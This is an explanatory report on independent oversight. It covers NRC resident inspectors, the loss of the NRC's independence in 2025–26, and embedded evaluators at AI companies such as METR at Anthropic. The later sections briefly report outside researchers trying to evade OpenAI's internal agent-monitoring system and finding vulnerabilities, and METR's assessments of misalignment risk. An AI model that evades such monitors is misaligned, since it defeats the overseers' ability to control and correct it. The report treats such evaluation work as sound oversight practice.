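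Rotation also makes the job harder to fill, because residents have to uproot their families. The NRC (1997) reported that its residents had less experience than in the past and that the proportion leaving the programme had risen in each of the previous four years. With 119 posts, the agency has to find about 17 new residents a year under a seven-year limit, or about 12 under a ten-year limit, even if nobody leaves early.

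In September 2025 the commissioners extended the limit to ten years. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) cites "continued difficulty in staffing" the posts as the reason. Commissioner Hanson had voted for the change because compulsory moves made it hard to fill the posts and keep people in them (Hanson, 2025, *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*). The commissioners also opened the posts to applicants from the physical sciences as well as engineering, and told staff to let residents work from home full time for up to three years after a tour so that they would not have to move again immediately.

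Seven resident offices fell below 90% staffing in 2025, an improvement on previous years, according to *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026). If the 90% is an average over the year, an office with two posts falls below it when one is empty for more than about ten weeks. The agency also missed its target for giving residents experience at other sites, which is meant to keep them objective. Aird blamed the government shutdown late that year.

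There is little direct evidence on whether longer tours make inspectors less objective. When the NRC compared itself with other agencies, it found none that worried about this. The Department of Energy sets no limit on how long its representatives stay at a facility, and most stay for their whole careers. The Department of Agriculture also sets no limit for its food inspectors, though most move to other jobs after four years. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose programme is the most similar to the NRC's, dropped its limit in 2022 because it considered filling the posts more important.

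The comparison shows that other agencies manage without rotating inspectors, but it doesn't show that their inspectors stay objective, because it didn't measure whether long-serving inspectors find fewer problems than new ones. The NRC could test that with its own records by comparing the findings at each plant before and after the resident inspector changes.

In 2024 the NRC issued guidance that let managers waive the seven-year limit, partly for efficiency, while another document still treated the limit as absolute. The NRC Office of the Inspector General found that this inconsistency could undermine confidence in the regulator and create the appearance of a conflict of interest. The NRC responded by removing the absolute limit and keeping the waivers. Managers can still make exceptions under the new ten-year rule.

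### Fewer inspection hours

Much larger changes followed in 2026. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 had required the NRC to make its oversight more efficient, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered it to reduce unnecessary burdens on reactor owners. In July 2025 the agency told inspectors to carry out the minimum number of checks in each area instead of the average number. In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, King (2026) then proposed cutting the routine inspection of a typical site by 38% from its earlier level.

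| Area | Hours a year before | Proposed hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency planning | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Problem-solving, performance data and events | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

The commissioners approved the plan on 25 March, with changes. King had wanted to abolish a team inspection of how plants find and correct their own problems. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) records that the commissioners kept it but made the team smaller and its visits less frequent. They also cut the main engineering inspection from once a year to once every three years. Each inspection takes 175 hours, so the average falls to about 58 hours a year. In April they approved plans to halve the resources for security inspections, according to the NRC.

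Each plant keeps at least two residents, but their own routine inspections shrink by 232 hours a year per site, about three working weeks for each of two residents. They will use the time to help with engineering, security and emergency inspections that regional specialists used to do, and to cover gaps elsewhere. The commissioners ordered extra training for this work. One reason the training matters is that the residents at Davis-Besse were present and had access but did not understand what they saw.

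King defends the cuts by citing the industry's record. Over 25 years, the yearly number of events that could have led to core damage fell by about 60%. Unplanned reactor shutdowns have roughly halved since the early 2000s, despite a slight recent rise. Since 2015, the NRC has issued an average of about 70% fewer findings worse than green each year than before, though some of that drop came from changes in how it rated security problems.

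But plants improved while the NRC was inspecting them almost as much as before. By King's estimates, the routine programme took about 2,165 hours a year per site in 2000 and 2,012 hours before the cuts, a fall of 7%. The record can't show how well plants will perform with a third less inspection. Better equipment and maintenance may explain most of the improvement, in which case the cuts will do little harm. But if the prospect of inspection kept managers careful, the harm could take years to appear. King acknowledged that the agency might miss hidden faults and be slower to notice declining performance.

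One of the smaller cuts reduces the time inspectors spend reviewing boric acid corrosion, the danger at Davis-Besse. Most plants with this type of reactor have since replaced their vessel heads with ones with crack-resistant nozzles, so the risk is lower than it was in 2002. King based the cut on the industry's performance and a survey, which is close to the reasoning that led the NRC to ask FirstEnergy fewer questions.

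The NRC also raised the threshold for recording a finding in its public reports. A problem must now generally have had an actual effect, such as a shutdown or a safety system that would not work. Licensees must still correct smaller violations. King argued that the old test was too subjective and that inspectors treated similar problems differently. Under the new test, however, a resident who saw only rust and boric acid on the vessel head in 2000 might have struggled to show an actual effect without first proving that the steel was corroding. The regional office that covers Ohio declined to endorse the proposal, and the commissioners received an unpublished formal objection to the new test.

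The staff cuts are likely to fall mainly on the regional offices, which supply the specialists and supervisors a resident relies on. *NRC weighs slashing inspections as part of a wider agency shake-up* (Camacho, 2026) linked the plan to a reorganisation that moves resources towards licensing new kinds of reactor. The heads of the four regions will report to a new chief inspector, according to the NRC's *Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector*. This could make decisions more consistent across the country, but it gives one official more influence over how hard every region presses plant operators.

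The NRC plans to review the changes by December 2028 and can restore inspections if safety declines significantly. By then it will have fewer findings to judge by, because the threshold is higher and inspections are shorter. A fall in green findings will be weak evidence that plants have become safer, so the reviewers will have to rely more on shutdowns and equipment failures, which happen only after something has gone wrong.

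## The independence of the nuclear regulator itself

Resident inspectors are only as independent as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which pays, promotes and supervises them. The agency's five commissioners vote on its rules and its most important decisions. If the commissioners come under pressure to keep reactors running, an inspector who finds a leak has to report it to managers who feel the same pressure. Congress gave the commissioners several protections when it created the agency in 1974, but the president and the Supreme Court greatly weakened those protections in 2025 and 2026.

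### The split of the Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to encourage companies to build nuclear plants and decide whether those plants were safe. Officials who demanded an expensive safety system were holding back the industry their own agency wanted to create. In hearings that began in 1972, experts from the AEC's own laboratories questioned its rules for emergency cooling, and critics concluded that the agency was putting promotion ahead of safety.

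The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 broke up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and moved all of its licensing work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), under provisions now in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*. Promotion of nuclear power eventually went to the Department of Energy. According to The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026), Congress was content to leave promotion to the president, but separated safety standards and licences because those had suffered when mixed with politics and industry pressure.

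The same principle later became international law. Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a 1994 treaty, requires each country to give its regulator adequate authority, competence, money and staff, and to ensure "an effective separation" between the regulator and any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. The treaty sets no penalties. Governments report on their own compliance and question one another at review meetings. Article 8 also doesn't specify how far the regulator should be from elected politicians, who may also want new reactors.

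### Terms, party balance and removal

Each NRC commissioner has one vote and a five-year term, and may not hold another job. One term ends every 30 June, so a president who takes office in January would normally not have chosen three of the five commissioners until the third summer. The Senate must approve each choice, and no more than three commissioners may belong to the same party. The statute lets the president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", a form of for-cause protection.

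The other rules depend on the commissioners' protection from removal without cause. A five-year term means little if the president can end it after a month. The limit on party members doesn't help much if the president can dismiss the two commissioners from the other party and leave their seats empty. The Congressional Research Service (2026) observed that fixed terms and for-cause protection had together given officials considerable independence from the president, though it added that some appointees might follow the president's wishes anyway.

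The position of chair has always been less secure. The president picks the chair from among the commissioners and can demote the chair at any time. Since the chair supervises the staff and controls spending, a new president could change who ran the NRC from day to day without waiting for a term to end. But the former chair could stay on as a commissioner and keep voting.

### Fees that a licensee can't withhold

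The NRC's hourly bills to licensees and applicants cover only part of its budget, and annual fees cover most of the rest. Congress decides each year how much the agency may spend.

Nuclear licensees pay fees to the NRC, but they can't switch regulators the way a company can switch auditors. If a plant pays a private safety consultant $4 million a year, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract from 5% to 30%, that report costs the consultant $1 million a year on average. A harsh report costs the NRC nothing, because the plant still owes its fees and may owe more if the finding leads to extra inspections. The NRC can suspend the licence of a company that doesn't pay.

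Because the fees are compulsory, no one company can put pressure on the NRC by withholding them. But Congress sets the total, and the industry can lobby Congress. Pete Domenici, the senator who led the subcommittee responsible for the NRC's budget, later said he had threatened in 1998 to cut it by about a third unless the agency changed how it regulated.

Hourly billing has also drawn the opposite criticism. President Trump's executive order of May 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), accused the NRC of prolonging reviews in a way that maximised fees. The incentive is weaker than it looks, because extra hours don't raise the amount Congress lets the agency spend. When one applicant pays more in hourly fees, other companies mostly pay less in annual fees. Still, a slow review costs the applicant far more than it costs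 the NRC.

The order's remedy was a fixed cap on the total hourly fees for each review. Suppose the cap covers 40,000 hours at $300 an hour, or $12 million, and the reviewers then need another 5,000 hours to resolve a doubt about the emergency cooling. The NRC would have to find $1.5 million elsewhere in its budget. Its managers would therefore have a financial reason to decide that the doubt was minor, which they didn't have when the applicant had to pay for every hour of review.

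### Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan had joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety, but its main nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between regulating and promoting during their careers. A regulator who made trouble for the electricity companies might later need their cooperation, or work for colleagues who had wanted the plants to run.

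On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament, the National Diet, set up an independent commission to investigate. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO.

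The commission described a clear case of regulatory capture. The regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power to the plant, but the regulators did not make TEPCO act. The regulators had also told the electricity companies that they did not have to plan for a long loss of all power, then asked the companies to write the justification for this.

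The ministry was only part of the problem. The Nuclear Safety Commission, in the Cabinet Office, was supposed to check the regulator's work from outside the ministry, but it went along with the same decisions. An IAEA team that visited in 2007 judged the regulator effectively independent of the ministry's energy promoters, though it suggested making this clearer in law. Both bodies relied heavily on the companies for technical knowledge, and moving the regulator out of the ministry would not have changed that.

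In September 2012 Japan replaced both bodies with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, attached to the environment ministry. The prime minister appoints its five members for five-year terms with the Diet's consent, and can dismiss them only on limited grounds. Staff who join from a ministry that promotes nuclear power generally can't go back. This rule removes the hope of earning a better job there through leniency, which reorganisation alone could not do.

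In November 2024 the new authority showed that it could refuse a restart, rejecting one at Tsuruga because the owner couldn't rule out an active fault beneath the reactor. But in 2023 the government had reduced the authority's power by moving the decision on how long reactors may run to the economy ministry. The authority's members approved the related change to their own rules by four votes to one. The dissenter, Akira Ishiwatari, objected that the change did nothing for safety.

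### The order of May 2025

The executive order President Trump signed on 23 May 2025 blamed the NRC for the small number of new American reactors. Between 1954 and 1978, the United States authorised 133 reactors that were later completed. Only two of the reactors the NRC had approved since then had entered commercial operation. According to the order, the agency had tried to protect people from remote risks without considering the harm of having less nuclear power, including pollution from other fuels.

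The order made the NRC's mission "facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". This was partly Congress's idea, since the ADVANCE Act had already told the agency not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. The order went further in telling the NRC how to do so:

- decide on any new reactor within 18 months, and on extending an existing reactor's life within a year
- rewrite its regulations within 18 months, working with the White House budget office and the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting programme
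- cut staff overall, though teams that license new reactors could grow
- reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation does some harm
- set up a faster route for reactor designs that the Department of Energy or the military has already tested

The last of these brings back some of the conflict that Congress tried to end in 1974. For these designs, the NRC may look only at risks that the earlier tests did not address. The Department of Energy wants the reactors built, and its safety judgement now replaces part of the NRC's.

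### The dismissal of Christopher Hanson

Three weeks after the order, on 13 June 2025, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner whose term ran until 2029. Trump had first nominated him in 2020, and he had chaired the agency under President Biden. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the dismissal email said only that Hanson's position was "terminated effective immediately". The Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission* reported that he was the first commissioner a president had fired since the agency began work in 1975.

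Hanson said his dismissal broke the law. A White House spokesperson replied that organisations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Trump fires Democratic commissioner of independent agency that oversees nuclear safety* (2025). This was a policy reason, and the statute did not allow dismissal for policy reasons.

Supporters of nuclear power objected too. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, warned that arbitrary removals created uncertainty that could delay the industry's expansion, according to E&E News' *Trump firing of NRC commissioner jars agency’s leadership*. A reactor takes years to build and runs for decades, so its owner needs its approval to remain valid when the president changes. When Utility Dive covered the dismissal, Hanson had not sued. His chances of winning were poor, because the Supreme Court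 had just let Trump keep a member of the National Labor Relations Board out of office while her case continued.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The U.S. Supreme Court settled the main question a year later, in a case about another agency. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), because her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The FTC's statute allowed removal for the same three reasons as the NRC's. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, six justices ruled that this protection violated the Constitution. They overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision Congress had relied on when it created independent commissions.

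Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who answers to the voters. In his view, officials who use that power must therefore answer to the president, who must be able to dismiss them. Otherwise, he reasoned, voters can't tell whom to blame when an agency performs badly. He also argued that independent agencies are never free of politics, because an agency the president can't control tends to defer to Congress.

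Justice Sotomayor's dissent named the NRC among the agencies likely to lose their independence. She argued that the constitution values stability and impartiality as well as accountability to the president, and that presidents had other ways to influence commissions, such as choosing the chair and shaping the budget. She cited the FTC as proof that a president who can dismiss members at will can get round long terms and limits on party membership.

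The ruling covered only the FTC. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) cautiously described other commissions' protections as legally precarious. The Regulatory Review considered the NRC's independence gone, and the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) also read the decision as covering the NRC. The latter two are very probably right, because the court treated making binding rules and deciding cases against private companies as executive power, and the NRC does both.

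In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the court left Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal in place because of the central bank's distinct history. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which dates from 1974, has no similar history. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the dispute over Cook's removal would return to the lower courts.

| Protection | Position in late 2026 |
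|---|---|
| Removal only for stated reasons | Very probably unenforceable |
| Five-year terms | Still law, but the president can end one early |
| No more than three members from one party | Still law, but the other two seats can stay empty |
| Senate approval of new members | Unchanged |
| Three members needed for a vote | Unchanged |
| Compulsory fees | Unchanged, but the 2025 order calls for caps on hourly fees |

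The Supreme Court left open whether the president may directly dismiss officials below the commissioners, a question that could affect resident inspectors. The Congressional Research Service noted that the reasoning might also affect the job protection of ordinary civil servants. Inspectors rely on that protection when they report something their superiors would rather not hear.

### Faster licensing under political control

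By September 2026 the order had led the NRC to work on 27 sets of new rules and 71 guidance documents, according to a letter from two senior Democrats published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). They asked what decline in safety would make the agency restore a rule it had dropped, and requested every formal objection its staff had filed. The same month, the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its licensing and oversight rules, which Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* described as the latest step in carrying out the order.

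In November the agency narrowed the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts that Congress established to advise the commission. The committee will concentrate on new designs and significant safety issues. Both the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, and the committee's chairman supported the change, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The change saves experts' time on familiar designs, but someone must decide in advance which issues are significant, and the rust at Davis-Besse did not look significant to the people who saw it.

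Licensing has become faster. On 9 November the NRC issued a construction permit for four reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas, the third advanced reactor project it had cleared for construction in 2026. Simon August (2026) reports in *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump* that staff finished the safety review a month early. The plant needs a separate licence before it can operate.

Speed alone doesn't show whether the reviews are better organised or less careful. The formal objections the two Democrats requested would be better evidence, as would the number of times reviewers made applicants change a design. Any effect on accidents could take decades to show.

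Supporters of presidential control have a serious argument that an insulated agency may become too cautious, because people blame a regulator for an accident but rarely for a plant that nobody built. A president has to answer for electricity prices and pollution as well as safety. Acharya (2026), in *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*, reported that Nieh defended the agency's autonomy shortly before the Slaughter ruling but also argued that rising demand for power required faster licensing. The NRC also let Davis-Besse run until February 2002 even though it had full legal independence at the time.

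However, elections are a poor check on dangers that take decades to appear. A president can claim credit for a permit within 18 months, while a mistake in the safety review may cause an accident two or three decades later, under a successor. A commissioner with a secure five-year term will probably also have left office by then, but gains less from announcing the permit. Voters' control is also indirect, since few people choose a president because of reactor licensing.

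According to The Regulatory Review, other institutions will have to compensate. Courts can overturn a licence that breaks the law, but usually only after the NRC has granted it, and judges know little about reactors. Insurers may act sooner, because American law requires plant owners to carry private insurance, and an insurer that distrusts a design can charge more for it whatever the president wants.

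Congress also has more influence than the removal ruling suggests. Democrats won control of both houses in November. From January 2027 they will lead the committees that oversee the NRC and can then demand the answers they requested in September. But efforts to speed up licensing have support from both parties. *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill* (Finan, 2026) describes six bills, on matters such as hearings, technical review and staffing, that a House committee approved unanimously. Finan argues that they will last only if they preserve safety oversight and public confidence.

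### Basing AI oversight on a government body

A federal commission that licensed AI models or fined their developers would use executive power, so after Slaughter the president could dismiss its members at will. A company that failed to persuade the commission to approve a model could lobby the White House instead. A proposed "NRC for AI" therefore wouldn't necessarily have the independence that Congress gave the NRC.

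Congress could still discourage presidents from dismissing commissioners. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members, or more than a simple majority vote, before a commission can act. Suppose an AI commission had five members, no more than three from one party, and needed four votes to license a model. A president who dismissed both members from the other party would leave only three, too few to license any model, including those the president wanted released. The commission would need an exception for emergencies, or the same rule could prevent it from halting a dangerous model.

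Another option is to have one body investigate and another decide. The Supreme Court left room for independent bodies that only investigate and inform, particularly those that help Congress. The audit office GAO, which criticised the NRC over Davis-Besse, already works this way. Its head serves a 15-year term, and the president can't remove them. A similar office could test AI models and publish the results, while a commission under the president decided how to respond. Publication would make it harder for the president to hide a bad result, though the president could still ignore it.

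Where a government puts its AI experts matters as well. The American centre that tests AI models, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, is part of the Commerce Department, whose job is to help American companies sell their products. Britain set up its AI Security Institute in the department that promotes its technology industry. Both bodies mainly test and advise, so the conflict of interest is less serious than it was in Japan. If either gained the power to block a model, Article 8 would be a good test of whether it should stay in its department.

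Compulsory fees would also work for an AI regulator, but while the NRC spreads its costs over dozens of plants, an AI regulator might collect most of its money from five or six developers. If a developer that paid 30% of the budget moved its work abroad or went bankrupt, the regulator would lose that income. A reserve fund, or a government guarantee to cover the gap, would keep the regulator from depending financially on its largest company's success.

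The president cannot remove state regulators. California's attorney general, who enforces the state's AI safety law SB 53, answers to California's voters. But Congress can override state law, and a state that depends on AI companies for jobs and tax revenue has reason to be lenient with them.

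## Outside evaluators placed inside AI companies

No government agency stations inspectors inside AI companies the way the NRC stations them at nuclear plants. The nearest equivalent is an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to hosting such evaluators, as Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

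*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for a federal law, along with risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and a slower pace of development. Amodei wants the evaluators to check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. He cited banking as a precedent, because bank regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's own staff. Until Congress passes such a law, evaluators need a company's permission to work inside it.

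### The terms at Anthropic

The first team comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees have company equipment, desks and internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

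METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic has no veto, as Boero (2026) also reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. But Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive information in categories set in advance, and Anthropic decides which items fall into them. The company can't stop METR from concluding that a safeguard is weak, but it may be able to remove the examples that would convince a reader. METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's August Risk Report had this problem, because examples missing from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

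Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It does use large amounts of free tokens, the units in which AI companies measure and sell model use.

Anthropic has a very different arrangement with Accenture, the consulting firm it named in September as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture will attack the newest models to find weaknesses, assess whether they behave as intended and test their safeguards. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years and that Anthropic will fund the evaluation work directly. Anthropic said in the announcement that the money ought to come from a pooled fund or a government,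 but that neither source existed yet.

Accenture is probably too large to need Anthropic's money. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion were fees, they would average $200 million a year, while Accenture's annual revenue is around $70 billion. The commercial relationship is more worrying because Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and a finding that delayed a Claude model could disrupt Accenture's own work.

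*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei described the evaluators' place in the company as permanent, but the promise is voluntary. It also came the same week that a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic, accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives, and a company may find it easier to drop a promise once such attention has faded. Anthropic aims to have a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators' funding, access and independence.

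### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Accord

OpenAI has let outsiders examine its internal systems for shorter periods. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks trying to evade the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. In its October 2026 report on the exercise, METR also disclosed that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

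Two people exposed a large gap in three weeks, without the power to order a fix. But a company can prepare for a three-week visit and knows when it will end. An evaluator who stays all year can see what happens to testing in the days before a launch.

The nonprofit AVERI carried out an unpaid audit at Google DeepMind. AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but, like METR, accepts free use of their models, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). In February and March, METR ran a pilot on the risks of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

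The White House Accord should expand outside scrutiny, since its six signatories have until 31 December to hire outside auditors. Anthropic describes the pledge as covering external "auditors or evaluators", so either a yearly visit or a permanent team could satisfy it. Stanciuc noted in September that no standards yet specified what embedded evaluators may see or must report.

### METR's November assessment

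On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models help build their successors, the company's capabilities may grow faster than its ability to check them. Most of the work predated the October announcement, and the redaction terms were broader, allowing Anthropic to remove any non-public information.

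*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and interviews with researchers. The company could decline individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were far from certain, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

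METR could publish these conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

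Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Brinsa calls McCandlish the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, so he seems to have returned to the post he handed to Jared Kaplan in 2024. If so, the person defending the redactions also helps to decide whether Anthropic's models are safe enough to release.

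McCandlish's argument has some force, because if the evidence explains how Anthropic doubled its pace, publishing it might help less careful companies do the same. But the argument applies most strongly to the evidence that outsiders most need to see. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), written after METR's spring pilot, stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. Redaction became a much bigger obstacle when the question was how quickly a company was advancing.

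For example, evaluators might base a worrying verdict on ten pieces of evidence, six worrying and four reassuring. If the company redacts five of the worrying ones because they would help its rivals, readers see the verdict alongside one worrying piece of evidence and four reassuring ones. Readers who trust the evaluators lose little, but anyone who wants to dismiss the verdict can point to the published evidence.

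Evaluators can limit the damage by producing two versions of their report. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors publish a summary or redacted report and give the full text to the board, to executives and in some cases to regulators. An AI company's directors could then check whether the unpublished evidence supports the verdict, and a safety approver who agreed with the evaluators could cite that evidence to them.

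Even with the redactions, the public learned that Anthropic had sounded more confident in public than in private about how much AI was speeding up its research. In August the company had said publicly that the speedup had not yet reached a factor of two. In the private version of its report, which METR read, Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and conceded that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement may still have been accurate.

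### The case against METR

The pseudonymous critic SE Gyges (2026) doubts that METR can restrain Anthropic at all, and makes four objections in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* The piece was published in September, a month before Anthropic announced its detailed terms.

The first is that the two organisations' staff know each other too well. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties to a company would probably have to withdraw from auditing it. The ethics rules for resident nuclear inspectors are much stricter and discourage even social events that involve plant employees.

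The second problem is size. METR has told journalists that it has about 35 employees, and only some of them evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. The comparison exaggerates the problem a little, because a nuclear plant has only about two resident inspectors. But regional specialists support those inspectors, and the equipment they check changes slowly. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which would pay for 47 more people for three years if each cost $500,000 a year. It would be harder to find 47 people who can judge a frontier model and don't already have friends or shares at the companies that build them.

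METR's free tokens are worth money, even if it uses them only for research. Gyges also traces METR's finances to people connected with Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient, under an earlier name, funded the organisation that METR grew out of. It also funded a RAND Corporation programme that recently gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects the funders always expected this money to reach METR, but admits there is no proof.

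METR's ban on donations from AI companies' employees only partly addresses this objection, because it doesn't cover a foundation whose donors own shares in an AI company. That link is still indirect, since nobody at Anthropic controls METR's funding the way Anthropic controls whether Accenture gets paid.

The last objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement. Gyges ranks this below the others, but it may be the most serious. Even if METR hired more people, moved offices and found new donors, its evaluators would still need Anthropic's permission to enter the building. They might soften a report to avoid losing access, even if no one had threatened them.

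METR's record of criticizing Anthropic is the best evidence against the charge that it defers to the company. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report that dealt with AI automating research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few participants and overly broad questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic planned to correct the report, and METR posted its original criticism alongside the updated review. In October, METR called another of the company's assessments "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" (models pursuing goals nobody intended).

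An evaluator who feared losing access would probably have been gentler. But in both reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk was low, partly because of what the models still couldn't do. METR has not yet faced the harder case, in which its honest verdict would stop an important Anthropic launch.

Anthropic's main defence is that outsiders need deep access because the company can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some of that information would help criminals, and some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face and others, so it would not depend on METR alone. Having several evaluators should make it harder to hide a problem from all of them, and it also makes each one easier to replace.

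### Bank examiners and the New York Fed

Gyges objects strongly to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, because those supervisors work for the government and a bank can't send them away. Another reason for caution is that bank examiners have sometimes deferred to banks despite having legal authority over them.

The largest American banks have teams of examiners who work in their offices all year. In May 2012 the New York Times reported that JPMorgan had about 40 from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and 70 from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. None was stationed in the Chief Investment Office, the unit whose trades were then losing billions. Anthropic's six evaluators will have to choose carefully which teams they sit with, and the company's own risk staff may not know which team's work is dangerous.

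After the 2008 crisis, the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its examiners had missed so much. Beim interviewed about two dozen New York Fed employees. His confidential 2009 report described examiners as too deferential to the banks, and one interviewee said capture had set in within three weeks of the job starting. Examiners depended on bankers for information and didn't want to spoil the relationship. They were also reluctant to contradict their own managers, who preferred consensus.

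Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up, even if they were disruptive. In late 2011, the New York Fed hired specialists including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with experience at several banks, whom it assigned to Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no firm-wide conflict-of-interest policy that met the Federal Reserve's guidance. She said her superiors pressed her to change this finding and dismissed her in May 2012, after seven months, because she refused. The New York Fed denied this and said it based its decision entirely on her performance.

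Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, parts of which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published in 2014. In one recording, Fed staff discussed their concerns about a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander. One official worried that criticism might discourage Goldman from telling them about such deals in future. Neither the recordings nor her lawsuit settled whether her finding about Goldman was right. A federal court dismissed the suit, ruling that the guidance she relied on was not the kind of law the whistleblower statute covered.

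METR's staff have more reason than the Santander official to protect a company's goodwill, because a bank has to give examiners its records, while Anthropic could decline METR's requests in the assessment published in November. But METR can publish a harsh verdict even if Anthropic dislikes it. Segarra had no legitimate way to take a disagreement to the public, because examination findings are normally confidential by law.

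| | Resident inspector | Bank examiner | METR's evaluators at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | NRC | A bank regulator, such as the New York Fed or the OCC | METR |
| Who pays | NRC, mostly from compulsory fees | The regulator, from its own income or fees on banks | METR's donors, though AI companies give free tokens |
| Access | Immediate, by law | Bank's records, by law | Similar to the company's risk teams, by agreement |
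| Publication | NRC publishes findings above a threshold | Findings normally secret, though formal orders may be public | METR publishes, but Anthropic can redact |
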